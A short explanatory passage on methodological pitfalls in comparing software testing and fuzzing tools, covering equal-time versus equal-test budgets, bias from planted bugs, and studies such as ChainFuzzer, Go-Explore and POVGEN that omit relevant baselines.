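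Testing methods can also rank differently when they are given equal time than when they are given equal numbers of tests, so a fair report gives both results. Random testing of trained policies, for example, did well under a time limit partly because it spent no time choosing tests.

Planted bugs can favour one method over another, as the deep ones did when SURW outperformed PCT. They also haven't had to survive earlier testing. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) points out that years of continuous fuzzing have probably removed the easy bugs from the program `file`, leaving the harder-to-reach ones. A tool that quickly finds planted bugs may find nothing in such a program.

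Some comparisons leave out the most relevant alternative. The ChainFuzzer and Go-Explore studies included no other tools. Nong and Cai tested POVGEN against fuzzers and directly prompted models, but not against other systems that combine language models with program analysis. Random testing with the same harness, oracle and time limit is easy to add, and it was a strong baseline in the policy tests.
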